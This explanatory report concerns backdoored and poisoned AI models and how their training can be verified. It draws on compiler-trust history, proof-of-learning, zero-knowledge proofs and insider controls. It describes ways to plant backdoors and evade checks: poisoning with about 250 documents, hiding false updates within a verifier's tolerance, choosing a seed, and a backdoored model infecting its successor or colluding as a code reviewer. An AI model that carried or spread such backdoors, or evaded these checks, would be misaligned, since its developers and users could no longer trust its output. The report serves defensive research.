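Thompson's target was the compiler, the program that translates source code into an executable. Programmers normally use an existing compiler to build its next version. Thompson described one that inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it inserted the instructions for both insertions into the new compiler. The attacker could then delete every trace from the source code, and each new compiler would still contain those instructions. Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code would protect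 someone who used an untrusted compiler.

Something similar could happen if AI developers use one model to write the training data or code for the next. A review of the new model's training code might find nothing wrong if the backdoor came from the model that generated its data.

David A. Wheeler proposed a defence in 2005 called diverse double-compiling, and proved in his 2009 dissertation that it works under stated assumptions. Suppose that A is a suspect compiler that supposedly came from compiling its own source code, s. The defender also needs a second compiler, T, from an unrelated source:

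1. Use T to compile s, which gives a new compiler, c₁ = T(s).
2. Use c₁ to compile s again, which gives c₂ = c₁(s).
3. Compare c₂ with A, bit by bit.

The files c₁ and A will differ because different compilers produced them. But if A is a faithful build of s, both follow the instructions in s, so they should produce identical output from the same input, and c₂ should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, c₂ will not contain it, so the two files will differ.

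Compiler T can contain backdoors, as long as none of them affects this particular compilation. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. A match shows only that compiler A corresponds to its source code, which reviewers still have to read. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. The method requires compilation to give the same result every time, and whether developers can repeat a training run that exactly is a separate problem.

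### Reproducible builds and SLSA

Reproducible builds extend this kind of comparison to ordinary software. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy of the program. Developers have to remove harmless sources of variation, such as the time of the build. Volunteers at Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, have done this for most of its packages since 2013. An attacker who tampers with one build machine then has to tamper with everyone else's too, or the copies won't match.

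SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google introduced in 2021, concentrates on records. Version 1.0, from 2023, has three levels above zero for the way developers build software:

| Level | Main requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the software was built and from what | Against mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
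| 3 | Isolated builds, with signing keys out of reach of the build's own instructions | Against tampering during the build |

These levels help a buyer confirm where a program came from, but do not show that its source code is safe. An early draft had a fourth level that required two people to review every change, but version 1.0 left it out.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

In 2020 attackers used SolarWinds' build system to reach customers of the company's network-monitoring product, Orion. Whenever the company compiled Orion, malware on a build server swapped in an altered source file and restored the original afterwards, so developers who reviewed the stored source code would have seen nothing wrong.

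SolarWinds signed the altered updates with its genuine certificate, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The malicious code stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation. The attackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. A second build on an uncompromised machine would have produced a different program. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results.

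A second build would not have caught the attack on XZ Utils, a free compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to the project and became a maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that could let an attacker control some computers through their remote-login service. The backdoor responded only to commands signed with the attacker's private key, the same protection that Goldwasser and colleagues used in their signature scheme for AI models.

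The saboteur was the person responsible for approving releases. Anyone who rebuilt the program from the official release files would have reproduced the backdoor, and a SLSA record would have correctly shown that the maintainer had released the program. Comparing those files with the project's public source code might have helped, because a script that activated the backdoor was only in the release files, but such files often contain extra material for innocent reasons.

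Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. The security company FireEye exposed the SolarWinds attack while investigating a breach of its own network. In both cases, people found the sabotage by investigating odd behaviour in working systems, not by auditing how the software was made. Having process controls is therefore a poor reason to stop inspecting products.

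### When process evidence has worked

Process evidence is most convincing when people know how a particular step prevents a particular defect. A manufacturer can calculate how many microbes survive a given amount of heat. Nobody has a comparable formula linking an aircraft developer's test coverage to the crash rate, or the screening of training data to the chance of a backdoor. An AI developer could start by measuring how many poisoned examples its screening removes, including examples designed to evade it.

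Independent checking matters more when the threat is sabotage. Wheeler's method and reproducible builds both force an attacker to corrupt several unrelated systems. XZ Utils had no such protection against its own maintainer. A reviewer from the same company may be enough to catch honest mistakes, but a senior insider could pressure that reviewer or choose a more compliant one.

The maker must also be unable to alter the records. Holloway and Graydon found that the aviation standard relies critically on the integrity of developers' records, but does not consistently require anyone to show that they are complete. That may be acceptable when everyone is trying to build a safe aircraft. To guard against a saboteur, an outside party could keep a fingerprint of each record from the moment it is created. This would expose later changes, but not a record that was misleading from the start. In the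 SolarWinds attack, for example, the stored source code was genuine, but the build server had compiled different code.

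## Can a training run be verified after the fact?

A developer can prove that a model came from the declared data, code and settings, but only if the developer prepared for this before training began. Exact checks of a whole run take so much computation that they have so far been practical only for small models. Other methods need less computation because they check only a sample of the run, but implanting a backdoor may take so little tampering that all of it falls outside the sample.

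Most methods rely on a training transcript, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines as the training settings, the data and the checkpoints saved along the way. A developer who kept no transcript has little evidence to give a verifier.

### Why repeating the run is hard

The simplest check is to train the model again from the transcript and compare the weights. This costs as much as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government using this method would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

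The weights probably wouldn't match anyway. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps three digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split long sums into parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware, which can change how the result is rounded. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so a tiny difference can grow. Repeating a training run can therefore produce different weights even if nobody tampered with the original.

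### Making the repetition exact

Developers can remove these differences by fixing the order of every calculation. This is easier on matching hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that a finished model gives bit-for-bit identical results on different chips of the same type with the same software and settings. Training is harder to make repeatable. According to *DASH* (2026), fixing the order of additions in attention can cut throughput by up to 37.9%, though better scheduling recovers some of the loss. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers have also made reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

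In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model whose training anyone can check, even on different hardware from the developer's, including an ordinary processor. Their company, Gensyn, trained the 1.6-billion-weight model on 400 billion tokens and published the data, the code, a fingerprint of the model's state at every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. If a step used an undeclared example, repeating that step with the published data would give a different fingerprint.

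The run took 48 GPUs about a month, and the exact method was about five times slower than ordinary optimised training. Partly for this reason, Gensyn used only about a tenth as much text as the developers of a comparable open model. Few companies are likely to accept such a slowdown for their largest models.

No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so Gensyn asks many people to check individual steps. A run at the usual batch size has about 85,000 steps, and an altered one will go unnoticed until an honest person checks it. The library that makes the calculations reproducible is proprietary, according to Donaghy and colleagues. Anyone who can't inspect it has to trust Gensyn's software, much as Thompson's programmers had to trust their compiler.

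### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a cheaper method that repeats only part of the run and tolerates small differences:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps and records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a fingerprint of those examples.
2. The developer signs the record and publishes it in encrypted form.
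3. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, or that they come with a proof of their own.
4. The verifier loads a saved checkpoint Wₜ, repeats the next k steps and gets weights W′ₜ₊ₖ.
5. The verifier accepts this part of the run if distance(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ, where δ is the tolerance.

If the developer left out or added a lot of data, repeating the training should produce weights that differ from the saved ones by more than the tolerance δ. A few poisoned examples might change the weights by less than δ.

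Jia and colleagues saved effort by checking only the largest updates. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this rule to influence which updates the verifier checks, and could hide false updates within the verifier's error tolerance. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of deep learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both robustness and scaling as unsolved.

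Jia and colleagues also designed the method to settle disputes over who owned a model, so they tried to stop a thief from faking a proof with less computation than training requires. A saboteur inside an AI company has access to the company's computers and may be willing to use extra computation to fake a proof.

Newer protocols fix some of these weaknesses. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a combined fingerprint of the checkpoints at the end of each pass through the data. A public source of randomness, such as the next block of a blockchain, then determines which segments the verifier will repeat. The developer can't predict the choice or change the checkpoints afterwards.

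Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, set the tolerance more carefully. They compare gradients, the lists of adjustments that training calculates, and measure in advance how much these differ between honest runs on different GPUs. The checks required 14.3% more computing. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one designed to stay within the tolerance, and honest segments failed at most 1.1% of the time. But the method covers only tampering that shows up in the gradients, not attacks on the running averages that the training algorithm keeps between steps. A buyer also has to trust whoever measured the tolerance and a majority of the committee that repeats the segments.

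### What a spot-check can find

Suppose that an attacker altered a share a of the segments and a verifier repeats m of them at random. Even if repeating an altered segment always exposes it, the chance of finding at least one is only:

1 − (1 − a)ᵐ

If the attacker altered 1% of the segments, checking 300 finds at least one about 95% of the time. If the attacker altered one in 100,000, the same check finds one about 0.3% of the time. In a run with 100,000 segments and one altered, the verifier would have to repeat 95,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

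Such a small alteration might be enough to implant a backdoor. In earlier experiments, models learned to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase from fewer than 900 examples. A typical step of Gensyn's run processes 1,152 passages, so 900 short examples would fit into one step. The model might need several steps to learn from them, but those steps would still be a tiny share of the run.

Su and colleagues add a financial deterrent, in which a provider who fails a check loses a deposit. With a 0.3% chance of getting caught, only a penalty of more than about $330 million would deter someone who stood to gain $1 million, and a financial penalty might not deter an intelligence service at all.

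### Testing what the model memorised

Choi and colleagues found a way to test every segment without repeating the training. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. They measure this for an example d and a checkpoint W:

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

The loss is lower when the model predicts the text better. If the transcript is accurate, the model should have memorised a segment's examples much more strongly at the checkpoint saved right after that segment than at the one before it.

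If the developer skipped some of the data it claims to have trained on, those examples won't show the jump. The verifier finds the range that contains the smallest 10% of changes among unseen examples, then calculates what share of the claimed training examples fall in it. If 5% do, the developer skipped at most about half of the segment (5% divided by 10%). In experiments on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, this test detected even small omissions.

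Added data is harder to find because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code equal to 5% of one segment, the memorisation test did not detect it. The weights did move unusually far during that segment, and rerunning the segment confirmed that something was wrong. But they say a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

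By testing 1% of the examples, the method can catch a developer who lies about much of its data, and this adds only about 1.3% to the computation used in training. The developer has to trust the verifier with its data, weights and code. The full protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data as it goes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer publishes commitments, which fix the data and the weights without revealing them, and then proves that each training step followed the declared rule. It could not produce a valid proof if it left out declared examples or trained on others. An auditor doesn't need to trust the developer or see the data, but everyone relies on the cryptography and the software that implements it.

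Proofs of training take a lot of computation to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), the proof covers every step in the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. Anyone can check it in about a tenth of a second, but producing it takes 22 minutes per step. At that speed, 85,000 steps would take about three and a half years. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) presents a much faster system, which proves a step for another network of 10 million weights in under a second. It still describes such proofs as feasible only for "useful, albeit limited, models".

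Fine-tuning is easier to prove if it changes only a small set of added weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved this kind of fine-tuning for language models with up to 13 billion weights. Proving one step on a single example took two to four minutes, and preparing the commitments took roughly another three to nine. For the slowest model, proving 10,000 such steps would take about a month, not counting the commitments. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for a similar approach.

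Some faster proofs cover much less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that proving most of the calculation for a model with 13 billion weights would take about 131 seconds. However, the proof shows how well a finished checkpoint scores on texts that an auditor chose, not how the developer trained it, so it has the same limits as any other behavioural test.

### Attestation by secure hardware

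Some chips can isolate a program from the rest of the computer and from the people who run it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how such a chip can also provide evidence of which software it loaded, a process called attestation. As the software loads, the chip calculates its fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier compares the fingerprint with that of the declared training code.

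This covers only the software, so the training program must also record a fingerprint of every file it reads. Adding or omitting a dataset would then change the record. Without that record, the dataset would leave no trace.

Attestation adds much less computing overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from encrypting the link to the GPU at under 7% for running a model with 8 billion weights, and close to zero for larger ones, though training may differ. Older systems protect only the main processor. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU and rechecks a random sample, so it has the same limits as other spot-checks. Large models are trained on many machines at once, but *Atlas* (2025), which proposes hardware-backed records for AI models, left attestation across training machines to future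 work.

The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and rely on the data centre's operator to protect the chips from physical tampering. This is reasonable when the developer rents computers from an independent cloud company. It is weaker when the developer owns the data centre, because a senior insider may have access to the chips.

### A faithful record of a poisoned run

Even a perfect transcript proves only that the developer followed the declared recipe, so verification will succeed even if the recipe contains a backdoor. For example, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their agents' training text. If they had declared that text as their dataset, repeating the run exactly would have reproduced the backdoor. A zero-knowledge proof would also have been valid, and the verifier would not have seen the poisoned text.

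Verification also has to cover the starting weights, because someone can honestly fine-tune a model that already has a backdoor. Jia and colleagues ask for a separate proof of any weights that the developer did not train from scratch, so that a thief can't fine-tune a stolen model and pass it off as their own. A verifier could use the same proof to check where the starting model came from, but the chain of proofs has to go back to random starting weights.

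A verified transcript is still valuable because it stops an insider from training on one dataset and showing auditors another. If investigators later suspect the model, they know they have the right data to search.

### Who chooses the random numbers?

Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. Goldwasser et al. and Bogdanov et al. hid backdoors in random layers. These backdoors enter only through the random numbers, so a verifier who repeats the training with the recorded numbers will reproduce the backdoor. Checking that the starting weights look random won't expose the CLWE backdoor.

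Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to zero-knowledge proofs in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. A developer who picks the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers, can bias the model even while training it correctly. They propose proving that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one, but this works only for simpler problems whose best solution is well defined.

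Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from fingerprints of the training data, so changing one example changes all the random numbers. But they also let the developer add a 32-bit number of its choice to allow several experiments, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible seeds. That is probably far too few for one of them to produce a hidden structure like the CLWE backdoor's by chance, but the developer could still pick a seed that suits its purposes.

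A joint procedure removes that choice:

1. The developer publishes fingerprints of the data, code and settings.
2. The developer, an auditor and a regulator each choose a secret random number and publish its fingerprint.
3. All three reveal their numbers, and anyone can check them against the fingerprints.
4. A standard formula combines the numbers into the seed.

As long as one of the three chooses at random and keeps the number secret until the others have committed, nobody can steer the result. The last to reveal could work out the seed before the others and refuse to continue, so the rules need to penalise refusals and record every restart. Secure hardware could generate the seed instead, but then everyone would have to trust the manufacturer.

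The training program must also derive every random number from the agreed seed. Gensyn's software does something close to this by calculating each number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Nobody has shown that random numbers alone can hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model, but agreeing on a seed takes almost no work compared with training the model.

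## Would controls over data, code and staff close the gap?

Controls over data, code and staff would close part of the gap. They can stop one person from secretly changing the weights or the training code, and they leave evidence for investigators. They are much weaker against poisoned text from the internet and against senior insiders who can overrule them. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many implants such controls would stop at an AI company.

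### Which control covers which route?

Banerjee and Aarne recommend most of the controls below. Each blocks some routes and leaves others open:

| Control | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing data and recording its source | Obvious poison, and changes to a dataset after approval | Harmless-looking poison from a genuine source |
| Two-person approval of changes to code, reward and settings | A lone insider's change, if the reviewer understands it | A change that looks like an improvement, or two people working together |
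| Limited write access to weights | Edits and model swaps by most staff | The few people who have access, and anyone who steals their passwords |
| Signed checkpoints | Any change after signing | An implant already in the weights at signing |
| Logs that insiders cannot alter | Attempts to hide who did what | Harmful actions that look routine |
| Separate teams for training and audit | An implant designed to pass tests its maker knows | An executive who controls both teams |

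An insider who altered the reward, which scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning, could teach the model a payload without adding any poisoned text.

For training data, Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that nobody can overwrite, regular fingerprint checks and a record of every filter applied. These measures would expose an insider who swapped a dataset after approval. The fingerprint checks would not detect poisoned data that was in the original download, because the fingerprints would still match.

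An insider might also weaken the filter that removes poisoned data. To check for this, a company can plant examples that the filter should catch. If the filter's detection rate fell from 99% to 50%, about 50 of 100 planted examples would get through instead of about one. The check could still miss a filter that an insider had weakened against only one kind of poison.

Signed checkpoints work well for a finished model because its weights should never change. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed value to compare them with. A developer could save them after every step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to take too much storage. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so 100,000 steps would fill 200,000 terabytes. Fingerprints of all those copies would fit in a few megabytes and could confirm that a saved checkpoint was genuine,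 but nobody could use them to rebuild a missing one.

Separating the teams keeps the people who train a model from knowing which tests it will face. Banerjee and Aarne would also divide the work on data filters, so that no single insider understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this slows people down, may produce worse filters and gives more power to the few who see everything.

### How little poison is enough?

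The data that developers collect from the public web is the hardest part to control. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of this data, which would make large models harder to attack. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

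The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Similarly, in fine-tuning, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

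Reading a sample of the data would be unlikely to reveal so few documents. The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if each had 1,000 tokens. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one.

Souly and colleagues used a very simple payload, gibberish, and did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output to German. But Hu and colleagues found that their agents' backdoor still worked on some prompts after clean training, even when only 1 in 200,000 tokens had been poisoned. That is about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents.

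### How good would a filter have to be?

Suppose that a filter removes a share c of the poison and that k poisoned tokens have to get through for the attack to work. The attacker must then plant:

k / (1 − c)

Banerjee and Aarne apply this to a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with k at about 287,000. If the filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to plant 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the data. If it catches 99%, 29 million are enough. They assume 1,150 tokens per document, but Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680, which would raise the 287 million to 420 million.

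Either way, an attacker facing the better filter needs 250,000 documents instead of 250. That would probably stop most people working alone, but not an intelligence service.

The formula assumes that every poisoned document is equally likely to be caught. An attacker with a copy of the filter could test documents against it and plant only those that pass, so Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep their filters secret. Filters also remove good text. A false-positive rate of 1% would remove a trillion tokens of it from this developer's data, which would probably make the model less capable.

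### Poison that looks harmless

A filter can only catch poisoned examples that look wrong in some way. The monitor that Lamerton and Roger used found some of their poisoned conversations, but those conversations openly encouraged violence. Two discoveries from 2025 suggest that poisoned examples can be much harder to recognise.

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the first, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell one model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. A second model trained on the remaining output may then become more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

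The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared when they trained a small set of added weights but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One model trained on numbers from a model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when these instructions matched the ones used in training. Without any instructions, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. An attacker could not rely on this method, although a preference that appears only with certain instructions resembles a backdoor.

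Subliminal learning also works best when both models come from the same base model. This is common inside AI companies, which may use one version of a model to write training data for the next. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend recording which model generated each example and taking extra care with data from the model the company is training.

The second discovery was the inductive backdoor, which a model learns by generalising. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. Someone who read the training examples would have found only good behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects such backdoors in training data.

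*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some poisoned data survives filtering even when the defender knows how the attack works.

### When AI writes the code and the data

AI systems now write much of the code and training data at the leading laboratories. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who said AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. A compromised model could therefore pass its backdoor on to its successor, much as Thompson's compiler did.

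Two-person approval is also harder when AI agents write the code. If agents proposed 10,000 changes a day and each took a person five minutes to review, a company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. It will be tempted to have another AI system review the changes instead. If that system is a copy of the model that wrote the code, its approval adds little, because a backdoor that makes one copy write a flaw could make the other accept it. A model from a different developer would be a better reviewer.

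Good records would at least limit the damage. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a company that discovers after nine months that its coding agent has a backdoor. Its customers have to treat every system they updated in that time as compromised, because they cannot tell the safe code from the rest. With a record of which model wrote each change, they would know where to look, though they would still have to find the flaws.

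### Collusion and senior staff

Suppose that an employee with access has a chance q of being malicious, and that a second person approves a malicious change with probability r. The chance that it gets through is:

q × r

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a staff member submits a malicious change and a 1% chance that a second person would approve it. Requiring both people's approval then lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But the chance that the second person approves may be much higher if they do not understand the change, and close to 100% if a malicious executive chose them.

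Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, Theranos and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as reasons to worry about leaders nobody can hold to account. A reviewer who does not report to the executive would help, and so would an outside organisation that keeps its own copy of the logs. Companies may resist because their data and training methods are valuable secrets. Wider access is also a security risk, because an attacker could learn how the filters work. One compromise is to let a few outside auditors examine the records on the company's premises, but buyers would then have to trust those auditors.

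Cost is another obstacle. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of these measures slow work down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

### Rules and company practice

Much of the existing guidance is about preventing model theft. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this framework covers theft, and that nobody has defined equivalent levels for tampering. Some controls help with both, such as limiting who can reach the weights, but others only help against theft. For example, a company can cap how much data leaves its network, which makes it harder to steal a file as large as a model but would not stop an insider from changing seven neurons.

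NIST's 2024 guidance on developing generative AI advises developers to check training data for signs of poisoning and to protect weights from unauthorised changes. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories that develop the most capable models to security measures that take insiders into account. Both documents are voluntary, and neither gives a buyer a way to estimate how often these measures would stop an implant.

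Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to publish more concrete guidance for every stage of a model's life. They also propose exercises in which US intelligence agencies test how secure AI companies are, and private security firms try to poison leading models. Such exercises could supply the missing evidence, provided the attackers tried methods the defenders didn't expect.

Banerjee and Aarne believe that AI companies are well aware of poisoned data on the public web but may underestimate insiders who can alter fine-tuning data. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft warn developers about employees who can change a model's weights before release. They advise companies that distribute models to scan every one and to show buyers where it came from and whether anyone has audited it. This advice does not show how well any company protects its own models.

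### Excluding models by country of origin

Someone who downloads a model usually has no evidence about how its developer trained it. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives, want to exclude Chinese models from sensitive uses because of where they come from. They published their report on November 20, 2026 (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

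According to the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also published, Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations. One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also recommend systematic testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", so they do not reject inspection altogether. A bipartisan bill introduced in 2025 would have kept federal agencies from using such models without special approval (MeriTalk, 2025).

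This is a form of process control, since it judges a model by who made it. The argument for it is that the Chinese government could order a developer to add a backdoor, and an American buyer could not reliably detect it through an audit or the developer's records. The chairs also want to act early, and compare the situation to that of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company whose equipment spread through American networks despite a warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE.

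Critics can reply that no known case justifies the rule. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) summarises reporting by Rest of World that, as of August, nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. The upload attempt that Cohere found in October was probably a quirk of training. But audits often miss narrow backdoors, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exist. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that companies should use excellent open models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026).

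Excluding Chinese models would also be expensive. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one embedded model could take six months. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's models on servers in the United States. Hosting them there makes customers' data less likely to reach China, but would not remove a backdoor from the weights.

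The rule would also be hard to enforce, because anyone can download a model, adapt it and release it under another name. A bill of materials would help only if suppliers filled it in honestly. A ban on Chinese models would not protect against an insider at an American company or poisoned web pages that American developers collect.

### Scanning, process controls and limits on use

Scanning is the most practical first step because it needs no cooperation from the developer, and it also catches simpler threats. War on the Rocks reports that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had identified over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site. A buyer would want to know about such files, even though a suspicious file is not the same as a backdoor in the weights.

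Government testing is useful in a similar way. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models. A buyer can learn from this how the model ordinarily behaves, but not whether it has hidden triggers.

The case for relying mainly on process controls is strongest when an organisation trains its own model or can demand records from its supplier. They can stop a lone insider from adding a backdoor that no scanner would find. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of the data's origin with audits of both the data and the finished model.

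Restricting what a model may do can limit the damage if every other control fails. Zeng and colleagues point out that the damage from their backdoor depends on the agent's permissions rather than on the size of the edit. An agent without internet access cannot download an attacker's program, whatever the trigger was. The researchers also advise users to keep passwords out of the agent's reach, record its actions and approve the important ones. But people use agents to save time, and each approval reduces the time saved.

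These limits do little against a payload hidden in the work itself, such as faulty code or a slanted intelligence assessment. They also would not help with the military drone that Banerjee and Aarne imagine, which fails to attack any target that displays a certain marking. Restricting the drone's permissions is useless because the payload is a failure to act. A buyer who cannot find out how the developer trained such a model can rely only on scans.
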